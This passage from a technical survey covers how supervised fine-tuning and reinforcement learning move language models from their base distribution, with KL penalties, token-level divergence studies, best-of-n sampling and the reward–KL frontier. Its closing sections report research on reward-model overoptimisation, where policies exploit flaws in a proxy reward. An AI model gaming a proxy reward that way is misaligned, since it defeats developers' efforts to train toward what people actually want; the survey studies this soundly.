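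A different argument links SFT to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat SFT on successful responses as maximising a lower bound on the expected reward. If J is the probability that the policy passes the check, the bound with its constants kept is

J(π) ≥ s × (1 + average of log[π(y)/π0(y)] over the reference's passing responses)

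The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u = π/π0. At a pass rate of 5%, both sides start at 0.05. Once SFT has fully fitted the filtered samples, every passing response is 20 times as likely as before, so the right-hand side is 0.05 × (1 + 3.0) = 0.20, while the actual pass rate is 1. The bound is now loose, but the policy that maximizes it still always passes. The looseness matters if the network can't fit all the examples or the run stops early.

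*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how Qin and Springenberg weight each example by π/π0 to tighten the bound. They keep the weights between 0.2 and 1.8 so that a few examples don't dominate.

### Demonstrations from people and stronger models

Demonstrations written by someone else need not be close to the reference. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives an idea of the gap for factual questions. In its experiment, Llama 3.2-3B, a small pretrained model from Meta, answered each training question five times, with three worked examples in each prompt, and a second model judged the answers. None of the five answers was correct for 67% of the questions in MedQA (medical), 48% in HaluEval (general) and 14% in SciQ (science).

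Five failed attempts don't show that a model can't produce an answer, because a model that is right 10% of the time would miss five times in a row with probability 59%. Still, SFT on these datasets trains the model to state many facts that it rarely produces by itself, which the paper links to confident false answers after training. Compared with training only on questions that the model seemed to know already, SFT on all the questions gave higher accuracy on MedQA (20.4% against 17.2%) but slightly lower accuracy on SciQ (62.7% against 63.9%).

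In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) blame most of the damage that SFT does to existing abilities on the distance between expert text and the model's own distribution. Their company, Writer, trained its model to carry out tasks with software tools. To build the training data, they turned a successful solution into an outline without its final answer or numbers and put the outline in a model's prompt. The model then attempted the task, and they kept the attempts that a judge accepted.

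The resulting distribution is that model's own output, conditioned on the hint and on passing, and it may still be far from what the model would write without the hint. Writer also kept the dataset when it moved to a more advanced base model for the final run. If the earlier model wrote the examples, they were no longer samples from the model being trained.

### Why does learning a reward first help?

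If SFT and reinforcement learning can have the same target distribution, training directly on the data should be enough. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, examines this puzzle for preference data. A developer can fit the policy directly to people's choices with DPO, or first train a reward model on those choices and then use reinforcement learning. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none.

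The paper proves that the two routes give the same policies under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward models can express exactly the scores defined by the policies' log-probabilities. With an entropy bonus and no reference, the best policy for a reward r has log π(y) = r(y) − log Z. As in DPO, log Z cancels, so the reward that best fits the choices is also the log-probability of the policy that best fits them. The result extends to training with a reference if the network can represent the best-fitting policies. Both results assume that training finds the exact optimum.

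The two-stage route did better than direct DPO in experiments that trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise posts. Both routes used the same SFT checkpoint, preference data and DPO loss. The two-stage route sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, direct DPO won 49.7% of the comparisons and the two-stage route won 56.1%. A second pass of direct DPO over the data raised its win rate to only 52.2%.

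The paper's explanation is that checking a summary is easier than writing one. A network can learn a simple checking rule from fewer examples than a complete writing policy needs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all the policies the network can represent. In the paper's experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation.

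They also tested two tasks where checking should have no such advantage. With two-word summaries, the two-stage route led by only about one point, 23.2% to 21.9%. The other task used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the models weren't given. Direct DPO scored 0.354 and the two-stage route 0.352.

These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement of any kind. A reward that depends on a hidden text is also hard to learn, so an inaccurate reward model could have erased the gain in the ROUGE-L test. The experiments use preference data, and the paper extends the argument to SFT on demonstrations only by analogy. In RLVR, the answer checker supplies information that demonstrations may not contain. In that case, there is no reason to expect RLVR and SFT to agree unless the SFT data has passed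 through the same checker.

### Tying supervised training to the base model

Developers who want SFT to stay near the reference can add the missing term themselves. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds β × KL(π‖π0) to the SFT loss, so that β = 0 gives ordinary SFT. Zhu and colleagues use KL(π0‖π) instead. For ordinary SFT with that penalty at weight λ, the optimum is a simple mixture:

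π(y) = [p_demo(y) + λπ0(y)] / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.1, every response keeps at least one eleventh of its reference probability, so KL(π0‖π) can't exceed log 11, or 2.4 nats. In practice developers apply the penalty to each token, so a long response can still become much less likely, because each token's probability can fall to an eleventh of its reference value and these reductions multiply.

If the penalty and the SFT term both take the KL from π, the optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this as a model of KL-penalised SFT in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, although the real SFT loss takes the KL from the demonstrations. The geometric mean is an exponential tilt that uses Li and Liu's energy at a higher temperature. In the mathematics example, a geometric mean with equal weights gives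 the wrong answer 30%, the bare answer 42% and full working 28%. An equal mixture gives them 46%, 14% and 41%. The geometric mean favours the bare answer because neither distribution makes it very unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues add their penalty to a variant of SFT called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which reduces the influence of demonstrations that are unlikely under the model. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 2 7B on medical questions after 10,000 examples, and for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics after 100,000.

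| Method | Medical | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| DFT with KL penalty | 42.0% | 30.5% |

During medical training, DFT alone reached a high KL from the base model, while DFT with the penalty stayed stable. Staying close to the base model can't explain the whole gain, because adding a penalty to ordinary SFT removed SFT's improvement on the medical questions and made no difference in mathematics. The penalised version also didn't always beat DFT alone, scoring 27.2% against 27.7% with 30,000 mathematics examples.

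Du and colleagues used the same combination on a model with 744 billion parameters, with a penalty weight of 0.1. They write the penalty as KL(π0‖π) but compute it with Schulman's estimator on the tokens of the training examples. On those tokens, the estimator doesn't measure the KL in either direction. The penalty still discourages change, because it is zero when a token keeps its old probability and grows as that probability rises or falls. They also tried a weight of 0.02, but with a higher learning rate, so any difference between the two runs could come from the penalty or the learning rate.

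Wang and colleagues object that a fixed penalty keeps pulling the model back even after it has made useful progress. They first train an ordinary SFT model, then move the base model towards it in stages. Each stage aims at a blend of the current model and the SFT model, which limits the KL of a single step. On iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems, this method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18% to 94%. The model's average score on general tests fell from 57% to 53%, compared with a fall to 50% after SFT at a low learning rate.

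The theory doesn't explain why the model kept more of its general ability. With an equal blend at each of five stages, the starting model's weight falls to 1/32 if every stage reaches its target. The final model would then be almost identical to the SFT model and nearly as far from the base. The benefit probably comes from stages falling short of their targets, or from learning full token distributions instead of single example answers.

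## How far do fine-tuned models move, token by token?

The optimum of a KL-penalised objective can lie close to the reference or far from it, so only measurement shows how far a trained model has moved. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team measured the effect of RLVR at every token of a response by comparing Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions of it trained with RLVR to solve mathematics problems.

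The first version, SimpleRL, was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, usually with a KL penalty. The second version was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser limit on single updates. GRPO usually gives no further credit once an update has raised a token's probability by 20%, and DAPO sets that limit at 28%.

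Each RLVR model answered every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. At each token, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the RLVR model's next-token distribution and the base model's, and counted a divergence above 0.1 as a strong shift. For example, if the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the RLVR model gives them 90% and 10%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10 and KL(π‖π0) is 0.37 nats.

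### Most positions barely change

Under SimpleRL, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. Under DAPO, it was close to zero at more than 83%, even though nothing in DAPO's objective keeps the model close to its starting point. DAPO also improved accuracy more. The base model solved 8% of the AIME problems, the SimpleRL model 26%, and the DAPO model 45%.

The team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using DAPO with update limits of 20% and 28% to isolate the limit's effect. Training with the 20% limit changed fewer token positions, but the most affected positions moved further.

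These counts depend on how the team handled unlikely tokens. Its sampling software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 70% and discards the rest, and the team computed divergences on what remained. This truncation can hide a shift. If training raises a token from 72% to 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token and the divergence is zero, although the KL between the full distributions is about 0.28 nats if one other token held the rest. Truncation can also exaggerate a shift. If the top token rises from 69% to 71% and the runner-up has about 20%, the runner-up drops out of the second distribution and the divergence is 0.085. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found almost no change at the vast majority of positions, so truncation doesn't explain the sparsity.

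SFT changed many more positions than DAPO did. The SFT model was Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned for five passes over 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its shifts were larger and extended through the whole response, and SFT more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. However, the SFT examples came from another model, while DAPO trained the model on its own responses, so part of the difference may come from the data.

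### Where in a response do the shifts fall?

The average divergence is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. The team links the early shifts to choosing an overall approach, and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual responses vary a lot, with strong shifts scattered throughout.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found an even sharper peak in two other models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. KL in both directions was highest at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of one opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and of another from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. By the bound for a single event, these changes alone imply a KL of at least 0.7 nats in Olmo and 1.2 nats in Qwen. A base model given one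 of these openings as the start of its response recovers much of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

In the Qwen team's data, the base model was already confident at most positions that stay the same. Many of these positions are digits and operators in the middle of a calculation. SimpleRL's strong shifts were mainly where the base model had been uncertain, while DAPO also overturned some confident predictions. The word at a position is a poor predictor of whether it will shift. "The" is among the most frequent words at strongly shifted positions, yet the vast majority of its occurrences hardly shift.

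Divergence from the base model becomes more concentrated during training. The team took the final responses of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with DAPO and ran earlier checkpoints over the same text. Divergence grew steadily, and fastest at the positions already in the top 5% and top 1%.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

The accuracy gain could in principle come mostly from small differences at thousands of tokens rather than from the few large shifts. To test this, the team had the base model and the RLVR model write responses together.

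In the forward experiment, the base model writes the response, but the RLVR model supplies the next token wherever the divergence between their next-token distributions exceeds a threshold. After the RLVR model has supplied a fixed number of tokens, the base model finishes the response alone and the team checks the answer. The team gradually raises that number to measure how accuracy depends on it. In the reverse experiment, the RLVR model writes the response and the base model supplies the tokens at the strongly shifted positions.

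The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The table includes only swaps that changed the token, since the two models often sample the same token. In the first row, the RLVR model supplied 75 tokens per response, and 38 of them differed from the base model's choice.

| Exam | RLVR model | Tokens inserted | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
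| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base into RLVR | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RLVR into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base into RLVR | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base into RLVR | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
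| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RLVR into base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base into RLVR | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Replacing fewer than one in ten of the base model's tokens was therefore enough to reproduce the gain, and replacing about one in ten or fewer of the fine-tuned model's tokens was enough to erase it. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few made a measurable difference. The base model's replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable, and many meant the same as the tokens they replaced, yet they still caused solutions to go wrong. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 tokens from SimpleRL did slightly better than the SimpleRL model itself.

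For a switching rule based on KL, the team proves that the mixed text's KL divergence from the RLVR model is at most the threshold times the average number of tokens left alone. With a threshold of 0.03 and an average of 900 such tokens, the limit is 27 nats. That would allow very different behaviour, but the experiment shows that the ignored differences mattered little for accuracy.

Before every token, the software used the RLVR model to decide whether to intervene and what to write if it did. The base model doesn't have this help when it works alone, so the result doesn't show that it was only 38 tokens away from solving the problems by itself.

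In a related training experiment, the team gave extra weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed most, which raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight to the tokens that had changed least raised it to 44.9%. The team sees the gains as support for the idea that a few targeted tokens drive improvement, but the similar gain from the opposite weighting makes the experiment harder to interpret.

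### Choosing among the base model's favourites

At strongly shifted positions, the RLVR model's most likely token usually ranked high in the base model too. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. In around 30% of cases it was already the base model's most likely token, so training had changed only its probability.

Tokens that were very unlikely under the base model rarely became the fine-tuned model's first choice. Under DAPO, about 5% of the first choices at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and under SimpleRL almost none did. The team notes that these rare cases may still matter, since they are more common in the DAPO model, which had the larger gain.

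Each token choice can be ordinary even when the combination is extremely improbable. If the base model would pick each of 38 particular tokens with probability 0.3, it would pick all 38 about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A token's rank at one position is therefore a poor guide to the distance between whole responses. The base model's probability of solving the problem is higher than this figure, because many other texts also reach the right answer.

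### Sparse does not mean close

By the chain rule, the KL for a whole response is the sum of the KL at each token, so a few large shifts can move a model far from its pretrained distribution. If 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token response shift by 0.5 nats each and the rest stay the same, the total is 20 × 0.5 = 10 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a billion to one in two.

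The positions that "barely change" can also contribute. If each of the other 980 moved by 0.005 nats, together they would add 4.9 nats. Response length matters even more. The swap counts imply responses of roughly 3,600 tokens under DAPO. If 17% of those positions moved by an average of 0.1 nats, the total would be about 61 nats. The real total could be higher or lower, since the team reports only Jensen–Shannon divergences.

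Recent papers rarely give the total for a whole response. Amini and colleagues' total of 6.76 nats comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives KL figures for reinforcement learning on looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, KL from the reference rose from 0.013 over the first 20 training steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model stayed close to its starting point, with KL reaching only 0.003. Four other runs with a very low learning rate ended near 0.0002.

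Training logs usually record KL as an average per token. If these figures follow that convention, 0.084 adds up to 25 nats over a 300-token answer, and 0.003 adds up to 0.9 nats. If 0.084 is instead the total for a response, the successful run hardly moved the distribution. The figures are still useful for checking runs within one project, where the unit stays the same. *Closing the Loop* recommends them as an early warning that a run isn't changing the model.

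### Beyond competition mathematics

The Qwen team found the same sparse pattern in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from a different developer, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The forward swapping experiment on Mistral used a threshold of 0.002, far below any of the Qwen thresholds, so it included much smaller shifts. Most of the evidence still comes from Qwen models solving mathematics problems with checkable answers.

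In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's instruction-tuned model, to correct or withdraw false claims in long factual answers. The reward came from small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. After training, the average KL per token was only 10–20% larger on unsupported claims, which the training was meant to affect, than on supported ones, with large variation between random seeds. This is compatible with the Qwen results, because the same average over a claim can come from one token moving a lot or all of them moving a little.

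Ye, Yang and colleagues (*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA-3-8B on factual questions about places. They sorted the questions by how often the pretrained model could already complete the fact, and varied the amount of training data from 60 examples to the full set. They then measured the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one at the first token of the answer, using test questions that the pretrained model handled well.

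The divergence fell between 60 and 240 training examples and then rose again. Ye and colleagues attribute the high divergence at 60 examples to unstable training on too little data. The later rise was largest when the pretrained model rarely or never got the training facts right. With facts it never completed correctly, accuracy fell from 55% after training on 240 examples to 45% after training on 1,920. More supervised training can therefore move a model further from its reference and make it worse at the task.

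Their measure leaves out much of the change, however. They kept only the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and rescaled both models' probabilities for those tokens to sum to one, because the pretrained model often began with filler words such as "the". Suppose those ten tokens together had 10% of the probability before fine-tuning and nearly all of it afterwards, in the same proportions. The full KL would be about 2.3 nats, but the rescaled value would be zero. Their curve shows how the preference among likely answers changed, and its values can't be compared with the Qwen team's.

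### Do small weight changes imply small distribution changes?

Reinforcement learning also leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, to within 0.00001, after reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight from its base model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT.

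This sparsity is separate from the finding about tokens. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so the number of weights that change doesn't determine how many tokens in a response change.

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in models trained with and without a KL penalty, and they attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Although sparse, the changes occur in nearly every weight matrix, and the change to each matrix has nearly full rank, so it isn't restricted to a few directions. When the researchers retrained two models from the start and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical weights and equal or better test scores.

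Rounding explains some of the unchanged weights. The released models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. The Qwen team trained its 7-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.000001, which typically moves a weight by about 0.000001 per step. A weight could drift for dozens of steps in a more precise copy kept during training and still round to its old value in the published file.

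Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, explain the rest using Fisher information, the sensitivity measure that Jung and colleagues used for SFT, computed separately for each weight. They prove that the average training gradient on a weight is at most the square root of its Fisher information times a factor that depends on the training signal. Most weights have little effect because they raise or lower the likely next tokens together. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that makes drinks in general more likely would raise "tea" and "coffee" equally and leave the choice between them unchanged.

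They then chose the most sensitive weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training and froze all the others. On a mathematics test, training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the accuracy gain from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Training random sets of the same size did much worse.

A sparse update can therefore have a large effect, because training tends to change the weights that most affect the output. If we ignore interactions between weights, the earlier formula for small updates gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats for moving one weight with a Fisher information of 10,000 by 0.01. Moving a thousand weights with a Fisher information of 1 each by the same amount gives a total of 0.05 nats.

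The overall size of the update is no better a guide. The Qwen team trained two models with reinforcement learning and with SFT, using the same number of examples and steps for both. Reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.3% of their total magnitude in each model. SFT changed them by 0.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.9% in the smaller one. These changes are all small, yet updates to the same 32-billion-parameter base model multiplied its AIME accuracy.

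Ye and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the size of a weight change can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. They took fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B models and reset the most-changed weights to their pretrained values. In a model trained on 1,920 facts that the pretrained model never completed correctly, resetting 20% of the weights removed 92% of the total change and raised accuracy from 45% to 55%. In a model trained on 240 fairly well-known facts, resetting 20% of the weights also removed 92% of the change and left accuracy at about 60%. Resetting a further 20% removed less than 5% of the original change, but accuracy fell to 11%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model returned to the pretrained model's filler words, which used up some of the 16 tokens allowed per answer.

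## How much reward does each nat of divergence buy?

Token-level measurements show how far a model moved, but not whether the gain in reward justified the move. For a given reference π0 and reward, there is a highest average reward that a policy can reach at each value of KL(π‖π0). These maxima form a curve called the reward–KL frontier. The exponential tilts lie on it because each tilt has the smallest KL of any policy with the same average reward.

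### The slope of the frontier

The slope of the frontier at any tilt is β, so at β = 0.1 a small increase in divergence adds reward at a rate of 0.1 per nat. The average reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the reward's variance, as in the comparison with heat capacity. The tilt's KL is its average reward divided by β, minus log Z. Differentiating with respect to 1/β shows that the KL rises at a rate of 1/β times that variance. Dividing the reward's rate by the KL's rate gives β.

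Each further nat adds less reward than the one before, because β falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and a correct answer has a reward of 1. Reward then rises at a rate of 0.43 per nat when the policy solves the problem 1% of the time, and 0.14 per nat when it solves it half the time. Once the policy always succeeds, further divergence adds no reward.

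Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the total gain of a tilt over the reference:

gain = β × [KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)]

The proof uses the fact that, for a tilt, log(π*/π0) equals r/β − log Z. Averaging this log ratio over π* gives the first KL, and averaging it over π0 gives minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the sum of the two KLs equals the gain divided by β.

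The gain also equals the covariance, under the reference, between the reward and exp(r/β)/Z, so a developer can estimate the frontier from reference samples before training. In the paper's tests, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. Reweighting N samples can't produce an estimated KL above log N, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples.

### The square-root law

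The frontier has a simple formula if the rewards of the reference's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) gives another of the same width, with its mean higher by σ²/β. The KL between two such curves is the squared difference in their means divided by 2σ². A tilt at K nats therefore gains

gain = σ√(2K)

| KL(π‖π0) | Gain in average reward | Slope (β) | Reference responses that beat the policy's average |
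|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1σ | 1σ per nat | 16% |
| 2 nats | 2σ | 0.5σ per nat | 2.3% |
| 8 nats | 4σ | 0.25σ per nat | 0.003% |

When rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ under the pretrained model, the largest possible gain in expected reward at KL divergence K is σ√(2K), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. No policy can do better because no policy's score J(π), its expected reward minus βK, exceeds β log Z. The gain is therefore at most βK + σ²/(2β) for every β > 0, and the smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K).

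*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same ceiling for all sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ceiling depends on the reference and the reward, so a better training algorithm can't raise it. If the tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma), the ceiling becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures the extra weight. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling at 8 nats rises from 4 to 8. Rewards with still heavier tails may have no useful ceiling.

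The square-root ceiling is of little use for pass-or-fail rewards. For a reward of 0 or 1, σ in the bound can be as large as 0.5, which gives a ceiling of √(K/2). At 2 nats this ceiling reaches 1, the largest gain possible for any policy. The actual frontier depends on the reference's pass rate.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula agrees with square-root scaling when rewards are Gaussian, although they say it disproves that scaling. In the Gaussian case, both KL divergences equal K and β is σ/√(2K), so their formula also gives σ√(2K). Their result is more general because it is exact for any reward distribution.

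### Best-of-n

A developer can also raise the reward without training the model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference, scores them all and keeps the best. The kept responses follow a new distribution, and its KL from the reference has a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

A response's rank u is the fraction of the reference model's responses that have lower reward. Any of the n draws could be the best, and the other n−1 all rank below it with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence from the reference is the average logarithm of this factor over the kept responses, which is log n − (n−1)/n.

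The table gives the KL for three values of n. The last two columns assume Gaussian rewards.

| n | KL from the reference | Average gain of best-of-n | Ceiling at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.8σ | 1.9σ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 3.2σ | 3.4σ |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 4.3σ | 4.5σ |

Best-of-n reaches more than 90% of the ceiling in every row, but the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with divergence from the reference. Moving 20 nats away would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt.

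Many papers treated the KL formula for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. However large n is, selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

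The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are almost certain to be different and no two have the same reward. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a billion, the bound is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000, but it is 7.2 nats for n = 60,000, which is too loose to be useful. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if every response has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously. Text can only approximate this because it consists of discrete tokens.

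The formula can be far off when an automatic checker supplies the reward, because all correct answers tie. With random tie-breaking, the KL for any n can't exceed that of training on filtered samples, which was 3.0 nats at a pass rate of 5%. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for repeated draws by using the winning response's probability under the reference model.

The best of n samples beats a single fresh draw from the reference at most n/(n+1) of the time. This limit is already 94% at n = 16, so the win rate levels off within the first few nats, even if the average reward is still climbing.

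### How close do trained policies come?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with the estimated frontier. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and giving safe replies to harmful prompts with Zephyr-7B. Both reference models had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The team drew 10,000 responses per prompt to estimate the frontier and varied n up to 10,000.

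Best-of-n lay on or close to the frontier at every KL the team measured. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though the team searched widely over training settings and reported the best runs. The team sees this as a structural limit of current reinforcement learning methods. The comparison doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from poor optimisation or from the difficulty of storing the tilt in one set of weights that has to serve every prompt. Best-of-n avoids that difficulty by searching afresh for each prompt.

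### When the reward is only a proxy

A policy on the frontier has the highest possible score for its KL, but this is useful only if the score measures what people want. In RLHF, researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward and use "gold reward" for the score that stands for what people want. As the proxy reward rises, the gold reward often rises at first and then falls, which is called overoptimisation.

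Most later work builds on experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges to measure gold reward would have required too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

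They fitted the gold reward with two formulas, where d is √KL(π‖π0) and the starting reward is zero:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the KL coefficient. The first term in each formula, a × d, is the square-root law, and the second is the growing loss from trusting the proxy.

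Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very near the reference, because its slope there is infinite.

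Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward from a larger sample can lower the gold reward, as happened with one question in the experiments. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy gave 10 answers, of which the top choice was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the top choice was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, so single questions don't follow the smooth curve of the average.

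Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy reward is a rise in the gold reward, so the gold reward grows more slowly but never declines. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

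Larger proxies allowed higher gold rewards, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. Larger policies gained less because they started from a higher level. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL with a 6-billion-parameter policy as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

A response that the reward model overrates gains more weight as β falls, as in the earlier example of a reward that favours rare bad responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging the scores of n reward models reduces the resulting loss in proportion to 1/√n. This holds only if the models' errors average to zero, so averaging would not remove a bias toward long answers that all the models share.

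### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference and affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run earlier.

At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as the theory of tilts predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. In this setup, the penalty was therefore a way to choose a stopping point. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained, because PPO limits each update.

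Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. The chapter offers no experiment to support this claim, and the measurements by Gao and colleagues are evidence against it. Those measurements come from one family of models and one set of PPO settings, so they don't rule out that the penalty helps with other models or settings.

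### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Since DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, the gold-reward curve might not apply to it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of data, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Using seven values of β, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

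For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. At small values of β, the largest models often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse while their KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest at a given β and overoptimised almost immediately. IPO kept the KL lower, and its win rate showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

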